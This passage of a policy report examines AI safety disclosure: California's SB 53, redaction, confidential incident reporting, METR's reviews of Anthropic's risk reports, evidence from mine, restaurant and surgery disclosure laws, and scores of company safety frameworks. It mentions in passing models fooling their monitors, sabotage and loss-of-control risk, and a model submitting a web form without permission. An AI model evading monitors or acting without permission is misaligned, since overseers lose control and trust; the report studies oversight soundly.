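Much of the cost of disclosure does not depend on a company's size. Suppose that writing a framework, running the tests and paying lawyers costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 20 per cent for one earning $10 million. A rule written to restrain the largest companies could therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

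Under SB 53's thresholds, smaller companies avoid most of this burden. The text archived by AGORA includes a finding that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company that trains no model above the computing threshold has no duties under the law, and a small company that crosses it has to publish only the basic transparency report.

The legislature acknowledged in the same findings that the exemption carries a risk, because a small company may one day build a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and that further legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must take into account that a company near the threshold would benefit from knowing whether it is covered before it starts training.

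There are few good figures for what disclosure costs AI companies. Charnock and colleagues did not measure the cost of their proposal, but they expect most of it to fall at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports would draw on test results and documents the company already produces.

### Limits on compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require sellers to include purely factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising. When a law compels other speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

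*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) depended on this difference. A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to send the Attorney General reports on how they moderated content, which the state would publish. The reports had to state, among other things, whether and how the companies defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp., the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. The federal appeals court for the region held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that the reports were not advertising and that they made companies take positions on politically contested subjects. The court suggested that a narrower law might have required companies to disclose whether they moderated a category of speech without defining it. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the disputed provisions.

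A developer could cite *X Corp.* against SB 53, though the decision doesn't settle whether the challenge would succeed. A safety framework isn't an advertisement either, and the law makes a company describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts strongly disagree. The state's best reply is that SB 53 concerns weapons, deaths and property damage rather than lawful opinions, and mostly requires a company to describe its own procedures. Preventing mass casualties is also a much stronger interest than informing users about content moderation.

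Rules on ethical testing may be more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than rules on catastrophic risk. A law that made chatbot companies publish their definitions of hate speech or misinformation would closely resemble AB 587. A duty to report the rates at which a hiring model selects men and women would be safer, because companies would be reporting numbers.

Courts could still strike down a law that required companies to file the same information confidentially. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the Attorney General the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. That case concerned freedom of association, so it is more a warning to lawmakers than a direct precedent for AI.

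### Designs between publication and secrecy

#### Redaction with stated reasons

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years.

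Readers can better judge a redaction when the company describes what it removed and why. "Two pages of prompts that defeat our biology filter, removed for public safety" shows what kind of evidence exists and why the company withheld it, while "Confidential information removed" gives readers nothing to question. A researcher could reasonably accept the more detailed notice and still object if the company had also removed the number of people who took part in the test.

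The five-year rule lets an investigator check later whether a redaction was justified. But the Act does not require the company to send the full text to the state when it publishes the redacted one, so unless somebody investigates, the company may be the only judge of which redactions were necessary.

#### Confidential reports and the annual summary

A large developer sends Cal OES a summary of its assessments of risks from models it uses in-house every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it sets by telling the agency in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but the Act does not require it to review the internal-use summaries, so a company could file them on time for years without being asked about them.

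Under California's Public Records Act, anyone, including a competitor, can normally ask for a copy of a document filed with a state agency. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and reports from employees who raise concerns. This gives companies some assurance that what they tell the state will not reach their rivals. However, the exemption covers whole reports, including passages that would be harmless to publish.

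From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on incidents. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on employees' concerns. Anonymity will be difficult because so few companies train models of this size. If the state described an incident in useful detail, people in the industry could probably guess which company was involved, so the report may contain little more than totals.

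#### The aviation system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same high ground after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA's analysts can call the reporter for more detail. They then remove identifying information and return the date-stamped part of the form that carries the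 reporter's name. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them, and puts anonymised reports in a public database.

The dated slip can spare a pilot a fine or suspension. The FAA does not use the reports as evidence for penalties. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will generally waive the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, but they give pilots a good reason to report near misses, such as almost landing on the wrong runway.

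Anyone designing an AI version of the aviation reporting system would have to choose whom to protect. SB 53's incident reports come from companies, but the aviation system mainly protects individuals. Engineers would be much easier to keep anonymous than companies, because there are thousands of them and only a handful of companies. An engineer who had accidentally left a test model connected to the internet could tell a neutral body within ten days and be protected from dismissal and personal penalties. The body could warn other developers without naming anyone. The scheme would also collect near misses, most of which SB 53 does not require companies to report.

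### Different readers for different information

Kolt and colleagues divide safety information into three categories and propose who should receive each. Governments would receive all three, and only they would receive details of development and deployment, such as training data, computing power and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive the other two categories, which cover risks and harms (including test results, incidents and near misses) and mitigations (including safeguards and security standards). Several of the team, including Kolt, did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry.

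Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, which would give each company a reason to join and stop others from using its information without sharing theirs. Under a voluntary version, companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. Governments would see the name of the company behind each report. Reports to other developers could leave the name out, although the kind of test described might still identify the company.

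The government bodies would need to keep secrets, understand what they read, act on it and remain impartial. Kolt and colleagues say governments have yet to build this combination of capabilities. They suggest splitting the work among agencies, with biological results going to a biosecurity agency, for example. Their scheme is a good way to share technical lessons, but it can't replace a published framework because it has no tier for the general public.

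Charnock and colleagues include the public in their April 2026 proposal, which covers models that developers use in-house for sensitive work such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining core systems. The proposal lists questions in four categories, each with its own risks and ways to reduce them.

| Category | Example question | Main risk of answering publicly | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
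| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones, for instance at cyberattacks? | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Publish in general terms or after a delay; give figures to regulators or under a confidentiality agreement |
| Usage | How long do the models work without human direction? | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | Publish a summary; show details to trusted evaluators |
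| Safety measures | Has the company tried to get a model to fool its monitors? | Shows attackers where the gaps are | Publish a general or redacted account; send the rest securely |
| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit, and who has access? | Discourages honest internal reviews | Publish the main rules; keep sensitive reviews confidential |

A company that cannot answer every question should start with four subjects: the worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, the differences between its internal and public models, its safety measures, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. It would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

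Until the risks are clearer, the proposal lets developers decide which answers to publish. It also depends on their honesty. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false written record could be used against them, but they concede that outsiders may not be able to verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

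Anthropic gave METR, an outside reader, that access in 2026, though the arrangement changed over the year. For METR's March review, Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and METR discussed the passages missing from the public version. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey on the use of models was weak evidence. The February report relied heavily on material that the public could not see, but METR did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave it out.

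In October, Anthropic still had the right to veto a review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic made no redactions to their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based this fairly light review only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report.

#### What METR saw

Two reports in November went much further and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may advance faster than its safety measures do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with employees. METR took no payment, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models.

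The data included training measurements, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

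Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

#### What the public did not see

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

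Readers could still examine one part of the case, an index that combines scores from many tests. It had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The case therefore depended heavily on the redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

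Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a strong version of the trade-secret objection, because revealing how to speed up AI research could increase the danger as well as help a competitor. The reason is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead, and readers of the redacted report can't tell how much each motive counted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the removed material was commercially sensitive.

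#### How the August report described the acceleration

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less definite in the private version. According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

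Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between that and two is far smaller than the uncertainty, so METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording mattered because the speed of progress has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a prosecutor would have struggled to call it false. But it left out the company's own doubt, and only someone with both versions could notice the omission.

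The redacted report was useful to other readers too. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted text. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the public report with Anthropic's published policy and concluded that the company had crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met that threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

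This case is fairly encouraging about giving an outside reader access, but less so about the redaction itself. METR could compare the public wording with the private estimate and criticise it freely. But its comment came almost three months after the August report, and Anthropic had chosen to grant the access and decided what METR could show. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report. A regulator with a right to the unredacted text could at least decide whether each redaction was necessary, without revealing the research methods to Anthropic's rivals.

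### Matching information to readers

Under the division below, the public sees the conclusions and the evidence that is safe to share, and the remaining evidence goes to people who can check it.

| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, thresholds and changes to them | Everyone | Outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise they have not read |
| Test design, number of participants, pass marks and overall results | Everyone | Experts can find mistakes, and these details rarely help an attacker |
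| Results of tests for discrimination and harm to users | Everyone | Customers need them to choose a model and use it safely |
| Weapons-related test questions and working attacks | Government specialists and vetted evaluators | Publication could help someone cause the harm |
| Detailed design of monitors and safeguards | Vetted evaluators | They can look for gaps without showing them to attackers |
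| Training methods and use of computing power | A regulator and an outside evaluator | Rivals could copy them, but somebody must check conclusions that depend on them |
| Risk from models used in-house | Conclusions to everyone; full assessments to the state and evaluators | People outside the company bear some of the risk, while the details may be sensitive |
| An incident that affects outsiders | Those people and the authorities at once; everyone in a later account | They may need to act before anyone knows the cause |
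| The technical cause of a failure | Other developers and the authorities first; everyone after a fix | Other models may have the same fault, and attackers could exploit it in the meantime |
| An individual's honest mistake or a near miss | A neutral body, which publishes the lesson without the name | People report more freely when a report cannot be used to punish them |
| A weakness in systems that others rely on | The government and the people who can repair it; a public warning without the method | Users can prepare while the method stays out of attackers' hands |

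## Studies of compulsory disclosure in other industries

SB 53 took effect less than a year ago, so nobody can yet measure whether it has made AI developers more careful. Researchers have measured the effects of older disclosure laws on mines, restaurants, heart surgeons and companies that lose customers' data. Most of these laws changed behavior, but the one covering heart surgeons probably harmed patients, and the best-known success is now in serious doubt.

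### Separating disclosure from other changes

Suppose injuries in a group of mines fall from 100 a year to 80 after a disclosure law takes effect. The law may have caused the drop, but better machinery could have too. Researchers therefore compare these mines with similar ones that the law does not cover. If injuries there fall from 100 to 90 over the same period, other causes probably explain 10 of the 20 fewer injuries in the first group, and the other 10 are the estimated effect of the law. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

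The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in the years before the law. They can also run a placebo test, which applies the same calculation to a place where no law changed. If the calculation shows an "effect" there too, it is probably picking up something other than the law.

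### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial reform. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must list serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, American owners must file a separate notice within four business days.

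All of this information was already public, because the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration had posted inspection results on its website since 2000, typically within a day. But few people visited the site, and it often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary, which made a parent company's record hard to work out. The rule therefore tests whether it matters where information appears and who notices it.

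*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines owned by SEC-registered companies with about 23,500 others between 2002 and 2013. After the disclosure rule took effect, violations per hour of inspection at the registered companies' mines fell by 11 per cent relative to the other mines, and injuries per hour worked fell by 13 per cent. The injury figures covered only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week, because these would be hard to hide. But output per hour in the coal mines also fell by about 7 per cent, which raised labour costs by an estimated 0.9 per cent of revenue.

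The number of minor violations, which companies do not have to include in their reports, also fell. It should have risen if inspectors had become more lenient once their findings had larger consequences, and had been recording serious violations as minor ones.

Investors may be part of the reason injuries fell. Before the rule, share prices did not noticeably react when the agency posted an imminent-danger order on its website. Once companies also had to file a notice, their shares fell by an average of 0.7 per cent relative to the market over five days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially those that promised socially responsible investment. The price effect is barely statistically significant, so this explanation is less certain than the fall in injuries. Christensen and colleagues also point out that senior managers must certify financial reports, which makes them look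 at their safety record every quarter.

The main weakness is that the rule followed a disaster, and public anger may have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that Congress passed after an earlier disaster and applied to every mine. Mines owned by listed and private companies responded to that law in much the same way. This eases the concern, though the anger of 2010 could still have had a different effect.

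This study is the best evidence for publishing records rather than reporting them confidentially, because the regulator already had every record and injuries still fell when a wider audience saw the records.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a card in the window showing their latest health inspection grade. The rule took effect in January 1998, although cities within the county could decide whether to adopt it.

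Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took about 5 per cent more than they would have with a B. Higher scores might only have reflected more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illnesses with other digestive disorders, and concluded that the cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent.

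Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the figure was published. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified debates over adoption and found that people cited the figure in 61 per cent of them.

#### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and his co-authors had been planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and could not understand why the effect in Los Angeles had been so easy to detect. They extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from five years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the original study began. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994 and was still fading when the grade cards were introduced.

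Salmonella fell across the region, even where grading had not changed. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the rate of reported cases fell by 41 per cent in 1998, compared with 20 per cent in Los Angeles. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its policy, and found about the same "effect". When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California using a corrected model, the effect disappeared.

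Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that admissions had still fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that this was implausible over an area of 55,000 square miles. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, the method showed an equally large effect across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. Handan-Nader and Ho's argument is stronger, because the outbreak explains both the timing and the geography.

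Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the cards may well have changed where people ate. But without the hospital result, it is hard to tell whether scores rose because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors graded more generously. According to the Transparency Policy Project, a separate study by Ho found grade inflation in San Diego.

The re-analysis does not prove that grading is useless either. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues noted that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. Admissions therefore vary so much that sounder methods could miss even a substantial benefit.

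### Heart-surgery report cards

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania started publishing both later that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon may notice signs of frailty that a database does not record.

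Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 2 per cent risk of dying and 20 with a 15 per cent risk, and the state's risk adjustment doesn't account for the difference. On average, 4.6 of the 100 die. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sicker patients, the published death rate falls to 2 per cent, though the surgeon is no more skilled. If a quarter of those 20 then die without the operation, average deaths among the original 100 rise to 6.6.

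Earlier studies had reported large improvements in New York, but they counted only patients who had the operation. *Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) followed everyone over a certain age who went to hospital with a heart attack, so surgeons' choices about whom to operate on did not affect who was included. It compared these patients in New York and Pennsylvania with patients in other states from 1987 to 1994.

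The report cards' one clear benefit was to match patients better with hospitals. Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but shifted them from sicker patients to healthier ones. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. In a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

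The study's data end about two years after Pennsylvania's first report, so it would have missed any slower improvements that hospitals made. It also relies on just two states, so any other change there in the treatment of heart disease could have affected the result.

Publishing the report cards appears to have caused both the good and the bad effects. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post that reviews this study and a later one, concludes that report cards affected quality and surgeons' choice of patients only when the public could see them. Confidential report cards might have given surgeons less reason to avoid sick patients, but also less reason to improve.

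### Data-breach notices and warnings about cyberattacks

By the end of 2009, 45 American states required companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen or might have been. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit, which makes it harder for a thief to open accounts in their name. The cost and embarrassment of sending notices should also encourage companies to improve their security.

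The number of reported breaches is a poor measure of how well breach-disclosure laws work, because the laws cause more breaches to be reported even if security is improving. AI incident reports are likely to follow the same pattern. If reports to Cal OES rise over the next few years, the cause could be worse behaviour by AI systems, better monitoring or greater willingness to report.

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted disclosure laws at different times, the researchers could compare states that had just passed one with states that had none. The working paper, which led to a journal article in 2011, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 5.7 per cent on average.

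The estimate is fragile, since the same researchers had found a reduction of only about 2 per cent with data up to 2007, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft* quoted their conclusion at the time that the effect was not statistically significant.

The main weakness is the data, because victims may not report a theft and, in one survey, 56 per cent did not know how the thief had obtained their details. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) still calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled". The damage to a company's reputation may also be brief. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by 0.6 per cent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but soon recovered.

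#### When everyone issues the same warning

Companies registered with the SEC must describe the main risks to their business. Companies that warned about cyberattacks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings were useful to investors. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks, and companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. The warnings then became less predictive of later breaches, according to a research review in *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). This finding does not show whether companies' security improved.

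AI developers could easily end up in the same position. Almost any capable model might help criminals, so a reader can't use a statement saying so to tell a careful developer from a careless one. The reader would need to know how much the model helps and what the developer has done about it.

### What made disclosure effective

#### A simple measure that readers can compare

Letter grades for hygiene let diners compare restaurants without reading inspectors' reports. Mine owners likewise had to report violations of the same federal rules, so investors could compare companies. Presentation also affects how people respond. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to others. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions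 by a further 9 per cent.

Readers of AI safety frameworks have nothing like this. OpenAI defined Tier 2 itself, and another developer's similar-sounding level may describe a more or less dangerous model. A legislature can't simply choose a standard score, because AI still lacks what Bommasani and colleagues call a "rigorous science of AI evaluation".

Lawmakers could still require some comparable facts, such as the number of days an outside evaluator spent testing a model and the number of people in a trial. These figures would make it easier to spot a developer that did much less than its competitors. They would not show that the others had done enough, and a company could report many days of superficial testing.

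#### A reader who can act

Diners can eat elsewhere, investors can sell shares and victims of a data breach can freeze their credit. The public has much less power over an AI developer, as Ananny and Crawford's criticism of transparency suggests. Business customers can choose a different model, but catastrophic risk gives them little reason to. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts is no safer for choosing one less likely to help a stranger make a weapon. The firm would find test results on false answers or discrimination more useful, but SB 53 does not require them.

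Investors are a more promising audience. They reacted to unsafe mines even though miners suffered the injuries, perhaps because they expected fines and closures or disliked owning part of a dangerous business. Romanosky and colleagues cite similar evidence from companies that had to publish their toxic emissions. Those whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions the most. For AI, investor pressure would work only if poor safety costs the developer money. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is unlikely to worry investors in a company with billions in revenue, though the prospect of losing customers or having to withdraw a model might.

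#### Results that are hard to manipulate

Government inspectors recorded the mines' violations, and Christensen and colleagues could check them against injuries too serious to hide. The surgeons could manipulate their results more easily because they could influence which patients were counted.

AI developers have more control over their results than surgeons did, because they choose the tests, run them and write the summary. A developer could skip a test that its model would probably fail, much as a surgeon could turn away a risky patient. It could also avoid publishing a transparency report on its most dangerous model by using that model only internally.

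Dranove and colleagues solved this problem by counting everyone who might have needed surgery. The equivalent for AI would be to count every model a developer trains above the legal threshold, including models it never releases, and to list every planned test before training ends, so that any missing result would be visible.

The table applies the three conditions to several documents that the report has already described.

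| Document | Simple measure? | Reader able to act? | Hard to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework under SB 53 | No: each developer sets its own thresholds | The Attorney General, if the developer breaks it | No: the developer writes it and can change it |
| Transparency report under SB 53 | Rarely: developers summarise different tests | Business customers, on the few points that affect them | No: the developer chooses and runs most tests |
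| Incident report to Cal OES | Not for the public, which cannot see it | State officials | Partly: the developer decides whether an event qualifies |
| Illinois audit summary | Partly: auditors all check compliance with the same law | Officials, customers and investors | More so: an outsider checks, but the developer hires the auditor |
| Selection rates of a hiring model | Yes, if all developers use the same test | Employers choosing a model | Only if someone else picks the test applicants |

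The last row scores best. Disclosure is likely to work better for common, measurable harms than for the catastrophes that the frontier AI laws focus on.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Restaurants and mines already had inspectors and binding safety rules, and publicity made that enforcement more effective. Federal officials inspect underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, and they imposed more than $152 million in fines in 2011. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they write about themselves, and it doesn't provide for routine inspections. The mine study is therefore stronger evidence for publishing the results of Illinois's audits than for publishing a developer's own framework.

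There are also too few AI developers for a similar study. Christensen and colleagues had thousands of mines in each group, whereas only a handful of companies train models above SB 53's threshold, and the law covers nearly all of them. Smaller developers would be a poor comparison group because their models pose different risks. The staggered starting dates of the state laws do not help much, because a company that changes its practices for California will usually sell the same model in New York, so New York cannot serve as a comparison.

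The effect of disclosure on the most serious AI incidents would be hard to measure because they are rare. Small numbers were already a problem in the restaurant study, where one outbreak was enough to mislead researchers even though Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s. If developers had ten critical safety incidents in a typical year, the total could easily vary between 5 and 15 by chance, which would hide a fall of 13 per cent, as large as the one in mine injuries. Catastrophes that kill more than 50 people should be far rarer.

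Near misses are more common, but counts of them also depend on how well each developer monitors its models. Researchers would need a measure that someone else collects in the same way for every company. An outside evaluator could, for instance, run a fixed set of tests on each new model for minor faults, such as submitting a web form without permission. It could publish the results for a randomly chosen half of the faults and withhold the rest from the public and the developers. If the published faults declined faster than the unpublished ones, publication would be the likely reason. The evaluator would have to leave out dangerous faults, because it could not responsibly hide those from the developer.

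## Studies that score what AI companies have published

There are too few large AI developers for a study like the one on mine safety, so researchers have instead scored the documents these companies publish. The scores show which promises and facts a company has put in writing. Older research on hiring tools and on face analysis comes closer to showing what happens after results about discrimination become public.

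### From checklist to score

A scoring study starts with a list of questions, such as whether a company names the outside evaluators who tested its model. A coder searches the company's documents for an answer to each question and gives full, partial or no credit. Because two people can read the same sentence differently, a second coder repeats or reviews the work. The researchers then average the scores, sometimes giving more weight to the questions they consider more important.

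These scores measure what a company has published, not how it behaves. A company can score well for detailed promises it ignores, even if one with more cautious engineers scores badly because its policy is thin. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, gave xAI 75 per cent for its commitments to tell the public about risks. xAI had already released its Grok 4 model without a model card, after promising in its framework to share evaluation results.

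### SaferAI's assessment of twelve safety frameworks

The xAI example comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, who scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions:

- risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet;
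- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts, and which measurements would show that a model exceeds that level;
- risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they still work;
- risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits the process.

A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). The table shows the results for the five companies with the most capable models and for two others, one at each end of the range.

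| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

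The ranking depends partly on how the scores are weighted. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, comes third because of its governance score. If only risk identification and risk analysis counted, Meta would average 25 per cent and G42 17.5 per cent. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework.

#### One criterion in detail

Criterion 2.1.1.1 requires a framework to describe, for every category of risk, the most harm the company is willing to accept. A description in words is enough. Meta received 75 per cent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each category, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI received 50 per cent because it gives a figure for misuse, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind received 10 per cent because it refers to a "heightened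 risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

The next criterion is stricter because it requires a probability as well as a severity. A company could meet it by stating that it accepts less than a 1 per cent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. No company scored above 10 per cent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give the probability it would tolerate. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether releasing a model was consistent with the policy.

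#### The weakest areas

Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on finding risks that nobody has yet identified, and the other four scored 10 per cent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent, since most frameworks describe research the company hopes to do. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, which is hard to excuse because the promise requires no scientific breakthrough.

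These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion, which was 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The ceiling is 75 per cent for governance but only 28 per cent for risk analysis. Companies could improve their governance commitments by copying one another, but no company in the industry has a good written answer on how much risk is acceptable.

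The ceiling may be somewhat too high, because the best answers to 24 of the 65 criteria came from companies outside the leading five, and a company whose models are less dangerous can promise strict precautions without giving up much.

Scoring also involves judgement, because the scale jumps from 25 to 50 to 75 per cent and reasonable coders could disagree about a borderline passage. SaferAI published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can re-mark any of them. But the criteria cover whether a process exists and not how good it is, so a company can earn marks for a clear threshold that it has set far too high.

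#### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The September 2025 version mentions only "historical rates" and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified its changes.

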